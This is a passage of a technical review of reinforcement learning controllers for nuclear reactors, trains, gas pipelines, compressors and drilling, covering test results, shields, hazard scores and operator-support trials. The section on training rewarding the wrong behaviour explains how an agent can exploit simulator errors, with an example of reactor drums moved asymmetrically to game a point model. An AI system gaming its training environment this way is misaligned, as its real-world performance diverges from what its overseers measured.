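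Tunkle and colleagues then added random noise to the power measurement, with a standard deviation of up to 5% of full power, and ran each noise level 50 times. As the noise increased, the agent soon outperformed the PID controller and moved the drums less. Part of this advantage could come from the set-up, because the agent also received the drum position and the previous power reading. The PID controller reacted to how fast an unfiltered signal was changing, which magnifies noise. Engineers normally filter such a signal, and the researchers recommend testing a filter next.

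### One step of a long procedure

Lee and Kim (2026), in *Autonomous Power-Increase Operation for a Small Modular Reactor Based on Task Analysis*, analysed the operating procedure to determine which parts need learning. Most steps in raising a reactor from zero to full power, such as starting the turbine, have clear starting conditions, so if-then rules can carry them out. The exception was boron dilution, in which operators gradually reduce the boron concentration to raise power and continuously judge how much to dilute and when to stop.

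The learned agent handled only this step, up to a checkpoint of 8% power. It trained for about 1,400 episodes in a simulator distributed by the IAEA and chose among a few dilution rates. Its inputs included coloured images of recent trends in power, boron concentration, reactivity (the tendency of the chain reaction to grow) and the rate of power increase. Rules controlled the rest of the climb to 100%. The whole run took 7 hours and 43 minutes, and power never rose faster than the limit of 0.5 decades per minute, a factor of about 3.2 each minute.

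Lee and Kim compared three controllers on the dilution step. A single if-then rule reached 8% power after 9,809 seconds but overshot and did not settle. The other two controllers were agents that used the same learning algorithm with different inputs. The agent with ordinary numerical inputs took 12,161 seconds and oscillated. The agent with trend images took 12,837 seconds and then stayed within 1 percentage point of the target. Its deviation was 27 times smaller than the rule's, but Lee and Kim deliberately kept the rule minimal and did not try to improve it. The other agent's failure is more informative because it suggests that information about recent trends mattered more than reinforcement learning itself. Lee and Kim interpret the results the same way.

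In another test, the reactivity signal periodically stuck at a false value. This slightly delayed the agent with trend images, while the rule took the reactor along a visibly different course. However, the rule relied entirely on the faulty signal, while the agent also had three sound ones. The limitations Lee and Kim list include the use of only one simulator and one fault, and the lack of a formal safety guarantee.

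### Accidents and failed equipment

During a loss-of-coolant accident, the reactor shuts down but its fuel keeps producing heat. Operators have to lower the pressure and temperature until the shutdown cooling system can take over. Cooling too quickly can damage the reactor vessel, so the procedures limit the rate to about 55 °C an hour.

Daeil Lee trained a soft actor-critic agent for this task in the compact nuclear simulator. Rules again handled the simple switches, while the agent controlled emergency water injection, the pressurizer spray, the steam generators' water supply and steam release. The agent's penalty grew as the plant moved further from a planned cooling path and from the target pressure. After more than 800 episodes, the agent brought the simulated plant to the required state within the limits. The thesis reports this result for one type of accident and does not compare the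 agent with another controller.

In *Evaluation of Noise Robustness of DRL-Based Autonomous Aggressive Cooldown Control*, Seoung, Bae and Lee (2025) examined how the choice of reward affects such a controller. They simulated a small leak combined with a failure of the emergency injection system. The agent's target was the maximum permitted cooling rate, 55.6 °C an hour. They trained the agent with four rewards and tested each version ten times. In the table, d is the distance from the target in °C an hour, and the first three rewards are zero when d is 5 or more.

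| Reward | Overshoot ratio | Mean squared error | Same, with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1000(1 − d/5), on both sides of the target | 61.5% | 9.51 | 9.65 |
| 1000(1 − d/5), zero above the target | 10.9% | 8.76 | 8.92 |
| 1000(1 − d/5)³, zero above the target | 17.5% | 4.25 | 4.31 |
| 1000 if d < 0.05, otherwise zero | 19.2% | 10.16 | 10.39 |

The first reward is the same for cooling slightly too fast as for cooling slightly too slowly, and it produced by far the most overshoot. The second gives no reward above the target, which reduced overshoot but did not eliminate it. The third rises steeply near the target and gave the smallest error, but it led to more overshoot than the second. Seoung and colleagues consider the third the best balance. An operator who must never exceed the limit might prefer the second, or set the target well below the limit. A component called a reference governor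 adjusts the target automatically to keep the system within the limit.

Noise in the signal for water flow to the steam generators raised the error by only 1.4% to 2.3%. The paper does not report the size of the noise or the variation among the ten runs, so the small differences in sensitivity between the rewards may mean little.

Researchers at the University of Sheffield and Rolls-Royce studied a different failure, the loss of a coolant pump in a submarine's reactor. This can force a shutdown, which leaves the submarine without its main source of power. *Reinforcement Learning Control for Natural Circulation in a Marine Pressurised Water Reactor Cooling System* (Montana, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) explores keeping the reactor running at reduced power instead, while rising hot water and sinking cold water maintain the flow. The submarine's tilt affects this natural circulation, so a sudden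 change of angle can cause overheating.

The simulated circuit has two branches, each with a heat exchanger and four heaters that represent the reactor. The agent switches heaters on and off. It receives one point per active heater, minus a fixed penalty whenever the temperature reaches the limit. The researchers trained it with proximal policy optimization, using random starting temperatures and angles. In the tests shown, the agent lowered the temperature after hot starts and then kept it below the limit. When the researchers reduced the cooling capacity of a heat exchanger, the agent switched off more heaters. They did not compare the agent with a conventional controller.

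To prepare the agent for modelling errors, Montana and colleagues disturbed its temperature readings by up to 1 K during training. They calculated which disturbance would make the agent least certain what to do, rather than adding random noise. After an initial transient, the resulting policy kept the temperature below the limit even with disturbances of 4 K. It failed at larger disturbances, though its reward fell more slowly than that of an agent trained on undisturbed readings.

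To see what the policy had learned, the researchers also trained a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions, to predict the agent's choices from the current temperatures of the two branches. The tree was up to 97% accurate on 6,000 recorded decisions, split between training and testing. It cannot replace the policy, because it does not use the tilt or the earlier temperatures, but it revealed that the policy has a strange rule of turning on all the heaters when one branch is much hotter than the other.

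Montana and colleagues argue that this is probably harmless because the physics of the simulated circuit prevents such a temperature difference. But the policy acts on measurements, and each branch has only one temperature sensor. If one sensor failed and gave a very low reading, the policy could enter that region without any real temperature difference. A simulation with working sensors would not reveal this.

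The case for using reinforcement learning here is that natural circulation is difficult to describe with the equations that conventional control design requires. But the agent learned from a simulator that has to reproduce the same flow, so the method still needs an accurate model, though not one simple enough to analyse.

### Recovery without a diagnosis

All these controllers had a known task. In an abnormal event, operators normally have to find out what has gone wrong before they know what to do. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Resilient Autonomous Operation for SMR Abnormal Conditions*, try to skip this diagnosis. A large Korean reactor has more than 80 abnormal operating procedures, and abnormal events account for 157 of the 183 unplanned reactor shutdowns in Korea since 2000. Three operators might supervise as many as twelve small modular reactors.

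Kim and Kim's system checks for weakened functions instead of named faults. They divided the plant into levels, from its overall purpose of keeping energy in balance down to individual valves and pumps, and assigned an agent to each function above the level of physical parts. Each function has a numerical test, which also helps determine the agents' rewards. Steam generation, for example, is healthy if the flow of water into the steam generators matches the flow of steam out to within 3%. Higher agents set targets for lower ones, which operate the equipment.

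The full design has 22 agents, but only the six that deal with steam generation were active. The simulator, the same IAEA model that Lee and Kim used, becomes unstable at more than about twice real time. The researchers therefore ran ten copies in parallel and trained for about 230,000 steps. The training covered two faults:

- a ruptured tube in a heat exchanger, with a severity of 30% to 60%
- a feedwater pump that loses performance, with a severity of 50% to 100%

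In each episode, the program picked a random severity and let the fault develop over anything from 0 to 30 seconds. This practice, called domain randomization, makes an agent less likely to memorise one course of events.

After the pump fault, the responsible agent started another pump, and the flows of water and steam returned towards normal. After the tube rupture, it opened a valve that bypasses the heat exchanger, and the flow began to stabilise. Kim and Kim call this a "qualitative proof of concept". They report no success rate or comparison with another controller, and leave repeated training runs and a wider range of severities to future work.

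Event-based and function-based procedures differ in whether the fault must be diagnosed first, and the same question arises for automatic controllers. Kim and Kim argue that a system which restores functions can respond to faults that nobody listed in advance. Daeil Lee, however, includes fault detection and diagnosis among the functions that an autonomous controller still needs. Montana and colleagues suggest training separate agents for different faults, which would also require a way to determine which fault has occurred. Korean emergency practice combines the approaches. According to the thesis, operators first try to identify the accident and follow the procedure written for it. They use function-based procedures if they cannot identify the accident or no specific procedure applies.

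Kim and Kim's experiment leaves the question open, because their agent may have learned to diagnose faults without explicitly labelling them. A single agent controls both the spare pump and the bypass valve. With only two faults in training, it could succeed by recognising two patterns of measurements and linking each to the right switch. It would then be a two-way classifier, and might respond to a third fault with one of the same two actions.

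An agent can also restore a function without removing the cause of the fault. If the agent had responded to the ruptured tube by starting the spare pump, the extra water might have rebalanced the flows while the leak continued. A test that only compares water in with steam out would count this as a recovery, but a crew that knew about the rupture would isolate the leak. However, a crew that waits for a firm diagnosis may let the function deteriorate further.

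A fair test would keep some faults out of training, include cases with two faults at once, and run the same cases with a controller that diagnoses the fault before acting. Kim and Kim plan to add faults such as the loss of a reactor coolant pump, but these would test their claim only if the agents had not been trained on them.

### When training rewards the wrong behaviour

A policy can score well in a simulator because it is good at the task or because the simulator is wrong in its favour. Write a policy's simulated score as

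J_sim(π) = J_real(π) + e(π)

where J_real(π) is the score that policy π would earn on the real plant and e(π) is the error that the simulator introduces. Training looks for the highest J_sim. Suppose one policy has a real score of 10 and no error, while another has a real score of 4 and an error of +8. Training prefers the second, with 12 points, although it is much worse on the real plant. The more policies the agent can try, the more likely it is to find one with a large favourable error.

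In the microreactor study, Tunkle and colleagues let one agent control the eight drums separately. It had the smallest error of any controller on the 200-second test, at 0.13% of full power. But it turned the drums about two and a half times as far as the agent that moved them together, because it rotated some inwards and others outwards. The simulator treats the core as a single point, so opposite movements cancel out. In a real core, they would make the power uneven across the core, which this simulator cannot represent.

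The wasted movement eventually hurt performance even in the simulator. This controller looked best in the short test, but in the long test drums reached the ends of their travel and could no longer help, and the average error rose to 2.22%.

The researchers tried to correct the behaviour by subtracting from the reward a penalty proportional to the difference between the fastest and slowest drum speeds. A low weight on the penalty had no effect. With a high weight, the agent tended to stop moving the drums, since stationary drums are perfectly symmetrical. Each training run also began with constant demand, so an idle agent did well at first. With an intermediate weight, training took several attempts and still did not produce symmetrical movement.

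Changing the controller's structure worked better. Each drum received its own copy of one shared policy, so drums in the same position always made the same movement. This ruled out the unwanted behaviour directly, so the designers no longer had to find the right penalty for it. The average error was 0.39% on the short test, about the same as the PID controller's, and 0.19% on the long one.

### How far the tests reach

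The following table shows which disturbances the main fault, accident and noise tests covered, and whether the agents had practised them.

| Study | Disturbances tested | Training | Were they new to the agent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daeil Lee, emergency cooldown | One type of accident | More than 800 episodes | No |
| Tunkle and colleagues | Noise; one disabled drum | Up to 2 million steps for one shared drum speed, 5 million for eight separate drums | Yes |
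| Seoung and colleagues | Noise on one signal during a cooldown | One agent described per reward | Noise apparently new, accident not |
| Kim and Kim | Two equipment faults | About 230,000 steps | No |
| Lee and Kim | One stuck signal | About 1,400 episodes | Apparently |
| Montana and colleagues | Noise; one weakened heat exchanger | Random temperatures and angles | Stronger noise yes, exchanger fault apparently |

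Most of the tests outside the training range involve faulty measurements. The only new equipment faults tested are the disabled drum and the weakened heat exchanger, with one example of each. Most of the studies report one successful training run per design, or the best agent found. Reinforcement learning results depend heavily on chance, as the repeated attempts with the symmetry penalty show, so one good agent is weak evidence that the same method would produce another.

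None of the studies reports a test in a second simulator. Noise and random fault severities vary the agent's training conditions, but the simulator's equations stay the same. If those equations leave out the distribution of power across a core, randomization within them will not teach the agent to account for it. An independently written simulator would probably contain different errors, so a policy that relied on the first simulator's errors would be more likely to fail in the second. Daeil Lee lists the difference between simulators and real plants and the noise in real signals as unsolved problems.

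*Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026) describes a learned controller for a fusion machine that confines hot plasma in a magnetic field. The controller has to keep the plasma from drifting up or down. The researchers built their simulator from recordings of earlier plasma discharges. To estimate the mismatch between simulator and machine, they compared the learned controller with two conventional ones under the same simulated conditions, including imperfect measurements and equipment limits. The learned controller then ran on the real device in more than ten discharges and kept the plasma position stable.

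That evidence comes from one machine and one short, repeatable task. Fission researchers could make a similar comparison for routine load-following, but they cannot repeatedly cause a loss of coolant in a power reactor to test the policy.

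## Railway and oil and gas simulator experiments

Railway researchers mostly study ordinary driving, while nuclear researchers often simulate accidents, because trains already have a separate system that brakes them if they go too fast or get too close to the train ahead. Oil and gas facilities also have automatic shutdown systems, but in some accidents the emergency action can itself cause damage.

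### Train operation and train protection

*A review of artificial intelligence in train driving and control* (Xie and Yang, 2025) divides automatic train control into three systems. Automatic train supervision manages timetables and routes. Automatic train operation drives the train between stations, stops it at the platform and controls the doors. Automatic train protection enforces speed limits and keeps trains apart.

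According to *Driving the future of autonomous train operation* (2025), the driving system calculates a speed profile that fits the timetable and the track, then sets the motors and brakes to follow it. The protection system receives speed limits and the position of the train ahead from trackside equipment. It uses these and the train's braking rate to calculate the highest safe speed at each point. If the train exceeds this speed, the system sounds an alarm, then applies the normal brakes and finally the emergency brakes. Railways typically require the protection system to meet safety integrity level 4, the highest level.

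Researchers apply reinforcement learning to the driving system. If a learned driver accelerates at the wrong moment, the protection system brakes, and the usual result is a rough ride and a delay. The protection system covers speed and the separation between trains, but not every mistake a driver can make. The driving system's tasks also depend on whether staff are on board. On the international scale of train automation, a grade 2 train accelerates and brakes by itself while a driver watches the track. A grade 4 train has no staff on board, so the system must also handle emergencies such as an evacuation.

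Researchers use reinforcement learning for timetabling and maintenance planning as well as for diagnosing point machine faults. *Learning to reschedule platforms* (Zhang, D'Ariano and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reassigning platforms and rescheduling trains.

### A metro driver with a shield

In *How to ensure a safe control strategy?*, Zhao (2023) lists earlier learned train-driving policies and finds that many simply subtracted a penalty from the reward when the train was speeding. The right size for this penalty can be found only by running several simulations, a difficulty Tunkle and colleagues also had with their reactor drums.

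Zhao instead put a shield between the policy and the train. The policy receives the train's position, speed and running time, and outputs a number from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full power). Its reward penalizes energy use, deviations from the schedule and sudden changes in acceleration. The shield checks each command against rules such as the speed limit. If a command breaks a rule, the program searches for a replacement. It simulates each safe alternative up to five steps ahead with the current policy, discards any branch that becomes unsafe, and takes the alternative with the highest expected reward.

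An agent trained with only a shield may never learn to stop proposing unsafe commands, because the shield corrects every one. Zhao therefore trained a second network to imitate the best complete journeys, in which the shield had already replaced unsafe commands with safe ones.

The simulation used Chengdu's Line 17, with eight sections in each direction and a 338-tonne train. Zhao tried the method with soft actor-critic and with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an older algorithm that outputs a single continuous action instead of probabilities. No train exceeded the speed limit on any section. The following table shows how often the shield intervened per journey after training, averaged over the 16 sections.

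| Learning algorithm | Shield alone | Shield, search and second network |
|---|---|---|
| Soft actor-critic | 40.7 | 0.09 |
| DDPG | 60.5 | 9.6 |

With soft actor-critic, the full system needed about one correction in 11 journeys. This low correction rate is better evidence about the policy than the absence of speeding, because the shield would also prevent a bad policy from speeding. Zhao tested a dummy policy that always demands full power. The shield corrected it between 34 and 163 times per journey, and Zhao notes that such a train may still complete its trip.

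Trains driven by the learned policies were often late. Zhao allowed a margin of 30 seconds, but the average delay exceeded it on two of the 16 sections with soft actor-critic and on three with DDPG. In the worst case, a trip scheduled for 86 seconds took 136 on average. The simulated trains appear to use much less energy than the real ones, but this does not establish a saving, because only the simulated figures include energy recovered during braking.

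Zhao also trained networks on one section and ran them on the others. On one of those other sections, the soft actor-critic network needed no corrections but took 391 seconds for a trip scheduled to take 204. A very slow train never triggers a speed shield, so a low number of corrections is good evidence only if the train is also on time.

### Unknown slopes and delayed brakes

Zhao assumed that the line had no steep slopes. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) tests a train on a slope that adds an unknown amount to its acceleration. The train starts 1,000 metres from a station and each second either accelerates or brakes at 4 m/s². The agent's reward is 10 for stopping in the target zone, −10 for passing the station and −0.05 for each step with neither outcome.

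A fixed shield must allow for the worst slope in its assumed range throughout the journey. An adaptive shield permits more actions as the train's movements reveal the actual slope. Both prevented every crash, but the adaptive shield had an average return of 7.0, compared with 5.5 for the fixed one. If all the journeys succeeded, these returns correspond to journey times of about 60 and 90 seconds. In one version of a second train task, an agent without a shield crashed about 94 times during training and still crashed occasionally in testing. The assumed braking is more than three times as strong as that of Zhao's metro train, so the experiment is more informative about the shields than about railways.

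Sophia University's *Researchers develop a new reinforcement learning framework* (2026) describes a train controller designed to handle delays between a brake command and its effect. Mingyu Lyu and Masafumi Miyatake based it on a recurrent network, which retains information from earlier steps and so can take recent braking into account. The controller learned from examples of expert driving before it practised by itself. A safety filter overrides commands that would break a speed limit or leave too little distance to brake.

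Lyu and Miyatake simulated track sections about two kilometres long, with hills and changing speed limits. Their controller learned faster than four other reinforcement learning algorithms, and its energy use was comparable to the theoretical minimum, which they calculated by dynamic programming. The university's account does not report how often the filter intervened, so it is unclear how much of the safe driving came from the policy.

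### Emergencies in a gas pipeline network

Guo, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Development of a dynamic control and dispatching platform for natural gas pipeline emergency situations*, trained an agent to respond to incidents in a regional gas network. They used a double deep Q-network, a variant of deep Q-learning that reduces errors in the estimated action values. Its inputs are pressure, flow, valve positions, gas quality and a risk score based on recent anomalies. The agent can adjust pressures, redistribute flow and open or close valves. Its reward initially weights safety at 0.6 and speed and energy use at 0.2 each, and the safety weight increases with the risk score.

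The researchers built a simulator from more than a year of operating records and used it to generate eight types of emergency, including leaks, compressor failures, pressure drops and sudden valve closures. They compared the agent's response times with those of seven other methods, among them PID control, fixed rules and model predictive control, which uses a model of the plant to plan ahead. The agent responded in 0.96 seconds on average, faster than the older methods.

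This speed probably matters little in a serious emergency. At the highest of six emergency levels, recovery took 25.4 minutes on average, and the response took less than a thousandth of that time. The share of measurements within safe limits fell from 99.0% at the lowest level to 91.7% at the highest, and the number of violations rose from 2 to 52. Guo and colleagues do not give these figures for any other controller, and some violations may be unavoidable after a major pipe burst, so it is unclear whether 91.7% is a good result.

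Other results are inconsistent. The abstract reports a 13.2% reduction in energy use, but a before-and-after comparison with a rule-based system gives 5.3%. The paper also gives 13.2% as the difference from an industry benchmark. The training settings list a memory of 10 past experiences and training batches of 64, which cannot both be right if each batch comes from that memory.

The platform also ran for six weeks alongside human dispatchers on a 12-kilometre branch line with three pressure-regulating stations. It made suggestions, which the researchers compared with the dispatchers' instructions, but did not control the equipment. The paper does not report how often the two agreed or which would have worked better.

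The network is designed to keep training while in use, so a statistical bound from earlier tests would no longer apply. Each update takes less than ten seconds.

### A sudden load on offshore compressors

A more cautious design leaves the existing controls in place. *Reinforcement Learning Supervisory Control with Fuzzy-Logic Reward for Multistage Gas Compression* (Torraca Neto, Giraldo and colleagues, 2026) simulates an offshore platform that separates carbon dioxide from natural gas, compresses both and exports the gas. Proportional-integral (PI) controllers, which are PID controllers without the rate-of-change term, operate the equipment. Other controls prevent surge, a damaging instability caused by too little gas flowing through a compressor. The agent can only make small changes to five targets that the PI controllers follow.

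In the test, the gas flow into the system suddenly rose by 20 kg a second. The learned supervisor reduced the total deviation from the desired pressures and flows by about 54% compared with PI controllers that had fixed targets. The supervisor came within 4–5% of a model predictive controller, which needed about 55 times as much computing time.

But the compressors overheated more often under the agent than under either alternative. The agent had 80–90% more temperature violations than the model predictive controller, and their total size was about 40% greater. The reward penalised overheating but set no hard limit on it, so the agent could trade it off against pressure control. Torraca Neto and colleagues conclude that practical use would require hard limits or a shield.

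The unchanged safety logic would still protect the compressors, but it might have to act more often, as in the nuclear regulators' turbine example.

### Gas kicks during drilling

While drilling a well, crews keep gas out with drilling mud, a heavy fluid that they pump down the drill pipe and back up the space around it. If the pressure at the bottom of the well falls below that of the fluids in the rock, gas can enter. This is called a kick, and if the crew loses control of it, the result is a blowout. The pressure at the bottom is approximately

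P_bottom = P_choke + ρgh + P_friction

where ρ is the density of the mud, g the acceleration of gravity and h the depth. The choke is an adjustable valve at the surface that holds back the returning mud.

In a 4,000-metre well with mud of 1,200 kg/m³, the weight of the mud contributes about 47 megapascals to the pressure at the bottom. If gas replaces 300 metres of mud, this contribution falls by about 3.5 megapascals, ignoring the weight of the gas. The crew has to partly close the choke to make up the difference.

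*A dynamic unified well-killing model for synergistic regulation of multiple well-killing methods* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains why killing a well is difficult. The crew has to keep the pressure at the bottom of the well slightly above that of the rock while it circulates the gas out. If the pressure is too low, more gas enters, and if it is too high, the rock fractures and mud escapes into it. In very deep wells, the range between these limits is often narrow. The right choke setting also keeps changing, because the gas expands as it rises and, in oil-based mud, may dissolve at first and reappear as free gas near the surface.

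Yang and colleagues' model calculates these pressures without reinforcement learning, and its results closely matched measurements from two wells. An agent could be trained on such a model, but this one does not simulate the period when the well is shut in (closed at the surface), which an agent would also have to learn to handle.

Reinforcement learning in drilling has mostly been applied to related tasks. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Applied to Managed Pressure Drilling*, an agent operates the choke while the crew connects a new length of pipe. Mud normally stops flowing during a connection, so the choke has to make up for the lost friction pressure, but no gas enters the well. *Deep reinforcement learning for automated decision making* covers cleaning and conditioning the hole. "Well control" has a different meaning in *Deep reinforcement learning for optimal well control in subsurface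 systems* (2022), where it refers to choosing production settings for an oil or gas field.

None of these studies shows that a learned policy can handle a kick. A conventional alternative is more developed. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested PID control of the choke in a physical model of a well, in *Physical Simulation Experiment and Result Analysis of Automatically Controlled Killing*. They automated the task because manual control is slow and causes large pressure swings.

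### Measuring how close a state is to failure

The compressor agent received a penalty only once a temperature approached or passed its limit. Fiorino, Naeem and colleagues (2024), in *Defining a Metric-Driven Approach for Learning Hazardous Situations*, propose a score that identifies dangerous states earlier. Their hazard indicator is the probability of reaching a failure state f from state s within l steps, added up over all failure states. A program can calculate it one step at a time. The probability h(f | s, 0) is 1 if s is the failure state and 0 otherwise. For any other starting state,

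h(f | s, l) = Σ P(s′ | s) h(f | s′, l − 1)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′, and h stays at 1 once the failure has occurred. A related risk indicator multiplies each probability by the cost of that failure.

Fiorino and colleagues' first example is a grid of 60 squares, one of which is a failure. The agent moves up, down, left or right with equal probability. If it starts just below the failure square, it has a 0.25 chance of entering that square on its first step. Five three-step routes also lead there, each with a probability of 0.25³, or about 0.016. The hazard score for three steps is the sum of these probabilities, about 0.33.

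During training, the agent explores freely until the score exceeds a threshold, and the program then steers it towards safer states. The researchers also tested this in a model of a hospital department where patients receive radioactive injections and must visit the rooms in the right order. The agent never reached a failure state in training with a threshold of 0.33, but sometimes did with a threshold of 0.5. In both cases it learned the same final policy as an agent trained without the score.

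The score depends on the agent's behavior as well as the state. In another version of the grid, the agent moves up with probability 0.7 and in each other direction with probability 0.1. The score is then 0.78 for the square below the failure and 0.11 for the square above it. A score calculated for random exploration could therefore be badly wrong for a trained policy.

Fiorino and colleagues did not test the measure on an industrial plant, where it would be much harder to calculate. The calculation requires a list of distinct states that the agent can fully observe, and the probabilities of moving between them. Twenty measurements with ten levels each give 10²⁰ possible states.

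Another difficulty is the number of steps, l, which the researchers recommend keeping small because large values can make the indicator less useful. If the agent acts once a second, an l of three covers only three seconds, but gas can take far longer to rise through a well. The score would be low for most of the gas's rise, even if the crew had already made the mistake that would cause a blowout.

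### Where a safe state exists

A low hazard score also does not show whether the agent has a safe option if something goes wrong. The industries differ greatly in whether such an option exists, how good their simulators are, and what protection is available.

| System | Safe state | Simulator | Independent protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metro train | Usually standing still, within about half a minute | Fairly simple mechanics | Covers speeding and separation |
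| Nuclear reactor | Shut down within seconds, but needs cooling long afterwards | Detailed, but limited to the physics and accidents modelled | Shuts down the reactor and starts emergency cooling |
| Gas pipeline | Damaged section isolated, though gas inside can still escape | Gas flow is well understood, but damage varies | Shut-off and relief valves cover some hazards |
| Well with a gas kick | No immediate one, because pressure can build after closure | Depends on uncertain rock pressures | Blowout preventer closes the well but does not remove the gas |

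A train travelling at 120 km/h stops in about 28 seconds and 460 metres if it brakes at 1.2 m/s², the maximum for Zhao's metro train. A train's motion depends mainly on motor and brake force, resistance and slope, so a simulator can be fairly accurate. Wet rails and worn brakes make the real stopping distance less certain.

Stopping is harder for a heavy freight train on a long descent. Freight trains in North America mainly use the locomotives' electric brakes, but they also need air brakes on steep slopes and in emergencies, according to the National Academies' *Long Freight Trains* (2024). Air brakes take time to recharge after use, so an agent that applies them too often can leave the train with less stopping power later, even if it never exceeds the speed limit.

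A stopped train can also endanger others, particularly if trains run close together. *Virtual coupling enabled trajectory optimization* (2025) applies reinforcement learning to groups of heavy freight trains that coordinate their movements without being physically connected. If the leading train makes an emergency stop, the trains behind must be able to stop as well. In a tunnel fire, it may be safest for a train to keep going to the next station.

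Whether closing a pipeline valve helps or causes an emergency depends on the state of the whole network. Closing a valve cuts off the supply to a leak, but it can also raise the pressure upstream and leave customers downstream without gas. Guo and colleagues include sudden valve closure among their simulated emergencies, but when their platform loses contact with part of the network during a pipe burst, it closes the main upstream valve while maintaining a minimum supply downstream.

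Closing a well stops the flow at the surface, but gas already inside can keep rising and increase the pressure until the rock fractures. If the crew releases too much pressure, more gas may enter. The blowout preventer, a set of heavy valves at the top of the well, cannot solve this problem because it only closes the well.

These differences determine how much a shield can guarantee. A metro shield can usually fall back on braking, and a separate protection system will brake if the shield fails. A shield for a drilling agent has no action that is always safe, so it would have to calculate the right pressure from a model of the well. An error in the estimated rock pressure could then make both the policy and its shield choose the wrong action.

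## Experiments with operators and updated procedures

A learned policy can also advise operators instead of acting on the plant. Safety then depends partly on how operators use the advice, which researchers can find out only through experiments with people.

### From fixed to updated procedures

A written emergency procedure contains the same steps whatever the plant's condition. Because it is meant to cover many situations, operators have to check many conditions and skip the steps that do not apply. Kang and Lee (2022), in *Concept of an intelligent operator support system for initial emergency responses*, counted 71 devices and instruments that operators of the compact nuclear simulator must check in the first emergency procedure, excluding diagnostic checks. Putting the procedure on a screen does not help much if the steps stay the same.

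An updated procedure uses live measurements to change what operators see. Software can select the steps that apply to the plant's current state, shorten the list by doing routine checks itself, or fill in a number such as a valve setting.

Kang and Lee's system uses if-then rules to select and shorten instructions. For example, it shows the instruction to stop the reactor coolant pumps only when at least one safety injection pump is running and the pressurizer pressure is below 97 kg/cm². In four simulated accidents, it reduced the 71 checks to between zero and three. No operators took part. Kang and Lee acknowledge that the checks also help a crew understand the plant's state, and they consider misleading or excessive information the most serious problem with such systems.

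Kang and Lee's *Conceptual design of dynamic emergency operating procedural system for NPPs* describes a later test of an extended version with seven graduate students. Each student handled a loss of coolant once with paper procedures and once with the software. With the software, the average time fell from 24 minutes 8 seconds to 12 minutes 30 seconds, and the number of errors fell from eight to zero.

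The error comparison is weaker than the totals suggest, because the researchers could observe 36 tasks per student on paper but only six with the software. On those six tasks, the students made two errors in 42 attempts on paper and none in 42 with the software. One student made five of the eight errors on paper. The time comparison is also biased towards the software, because the researchers assumed that a separate AI program would supply a correct diagnosis, while students using paper procedures had to make their own.

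Engineers can review each rule in a system like this before anyone uses it, but there are too many possible procedures to review them all. If each of 20 steps can be shown or left out, for example, the system could display about a million different lists.

### Searching for a response

Rules can only rearrange steps someone has already written. In *NPP Emergency Response Planning Utilizing Tree Search Algorithm and Deep Learning Models*, Bae, Jung and Lee (2023) argue that nobody can prepare a procedure for every combination of events and symptoms. They propose searching for a response during the emergency.

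The search builds a tree in which each node is a state of the plant and each branch is an action leading to another state. With 20 possible actions and five steps, there are 3.2 million sequences, too many to try. One set of learned models therefore picks out promising actions and estimates how good the resulting states are. Another model predicts how the plant's measurements would develop, because fully simulating each branch would take too long. The method improves through reinforcement learning in a simulator. The researchers tested it on the compact nuclear simulator with its emergency procedures, but their one-page abstract contains no results.

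The search can favour a response because of an error in the predictions, just as training can favour a policy that benefits from a simulator's errors. *Two-stage prediction model of nuclear power plant parameter trends* (Jung, Bae and Lee, 2024) addresses this weakness with a predictor designed to avoid large errors.

The crew also cannot have trained on a response composed during an accident, and no reviewer can have approved it beforehand. Kang and Lee's rules do not raise this problem.

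### An influence diagram and a learned agent

In *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024) gave a learned agent a much smaller role in a system that advises the operators of a simulated formaldehyde plant. An influence diagram identifies the fault and chooses the steps, and the agent only supplies a number.

An influence diagram is a probabilistic model that includes decisions and costs. It links variables such as flow, pressure and faults through conditional probabilities, which the researchers derived mostly from physical equations. For each possible decision, the system multiplies the value of every outcome by its probability and adds the results, as in the earlier calculation of expected rewards for fault labels. A tank explosion, for example, has a cost of about $1 million. The system then recommends the decision with the highest total.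 It repeats the calculation for ten one-minute steps, so it can warn of events up to ten minutes ahead.

To detect a fault, the program checks whether the measurements fit together. It calculates

conf(e) = log [P(e₁) P(e₂) … P(eₙ) / P(e₁, e₂, …, eₙ)]

Here e₁ to eₙ are the observations, such as a flow reading or the position of a switch. A positive value means they occur together less often than they would if independent. In an invented example, automatic control is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 4% of the time, but the two coincide only 0.1% of the time. The ratio is 0.95 × 0.04 / 0.001 = 38, and its logarithm is positive, so there is a conflict. The program then adds a possible fault to the observations and repeats the calculation. If a valve failure is present 0.1% of the time and all three conditions coincide 0.09% of the time, the ratio falls to about 0.04. Its logarithm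 is negative, so a valve failure would explain the conflict.

The diagram uses coarse intervals instead of exact values, because fine intervals would make its probability tables too large. The researchers therefore added reinforcement learning. Their agents use a refinement of DDPG, the algorithm Zhao tried on metro trains, and receive a penalty equal to the total distance of the measurements from their targets.

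In the first test scenario, the automatic control of nitrogen flow into a methanol tank fails and the tank pressure drops. The diagram detects the conflict between "automatic control on" and the low flow, and identifies a control valve failure. It recommends switching to manual control and setting the flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. The agent proposes 5.6, which is inside the range, so the operator sees the exact value. If the agent had proposed 8, the operator would have seen only the range.

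Restricting a policy to approved actions in this way limits how much harm the agent can do. If 5.6 is the best setting, the worst value that can pass the check is 4, which is 1.6 too low. But the check accepts any value inside the range, good or poor, and if the diagram recommends the wrong range, the check will reject a correct value. Any guarantee therefore depends on the diagram, which can be wrong. In the second scenario, the main nitrogen supply fails, but the diagram first attributes the fault to the control valve. A reassessment ten seconds later identifies the correct cause.

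### The trial

The researchers tested the system with 48 volunteers, mostly master's students in chemical engineering. All of them had a list of alarms and on-screen procedures, and the 25 in the supported group also had a box with the system's suggestions. Each volunteer worked through three scenarios of 15 to 18 minutes. In the third, a temperature control failed and participants could not repair it from the control room, so they had to call a supervisor and keep the reactor from overheating in the meantime.

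The following table shows the average times for 21 people in each group. Reaction time is the time until the first control action, such as switching a valve to manual, and response time is the time until the correct adjustment. The paper gives no unit, but seconds fit the length of the scenarios.

| Scenario and measure | Without support | With support | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, reaction time | 276 | 107 | below 0.01 |
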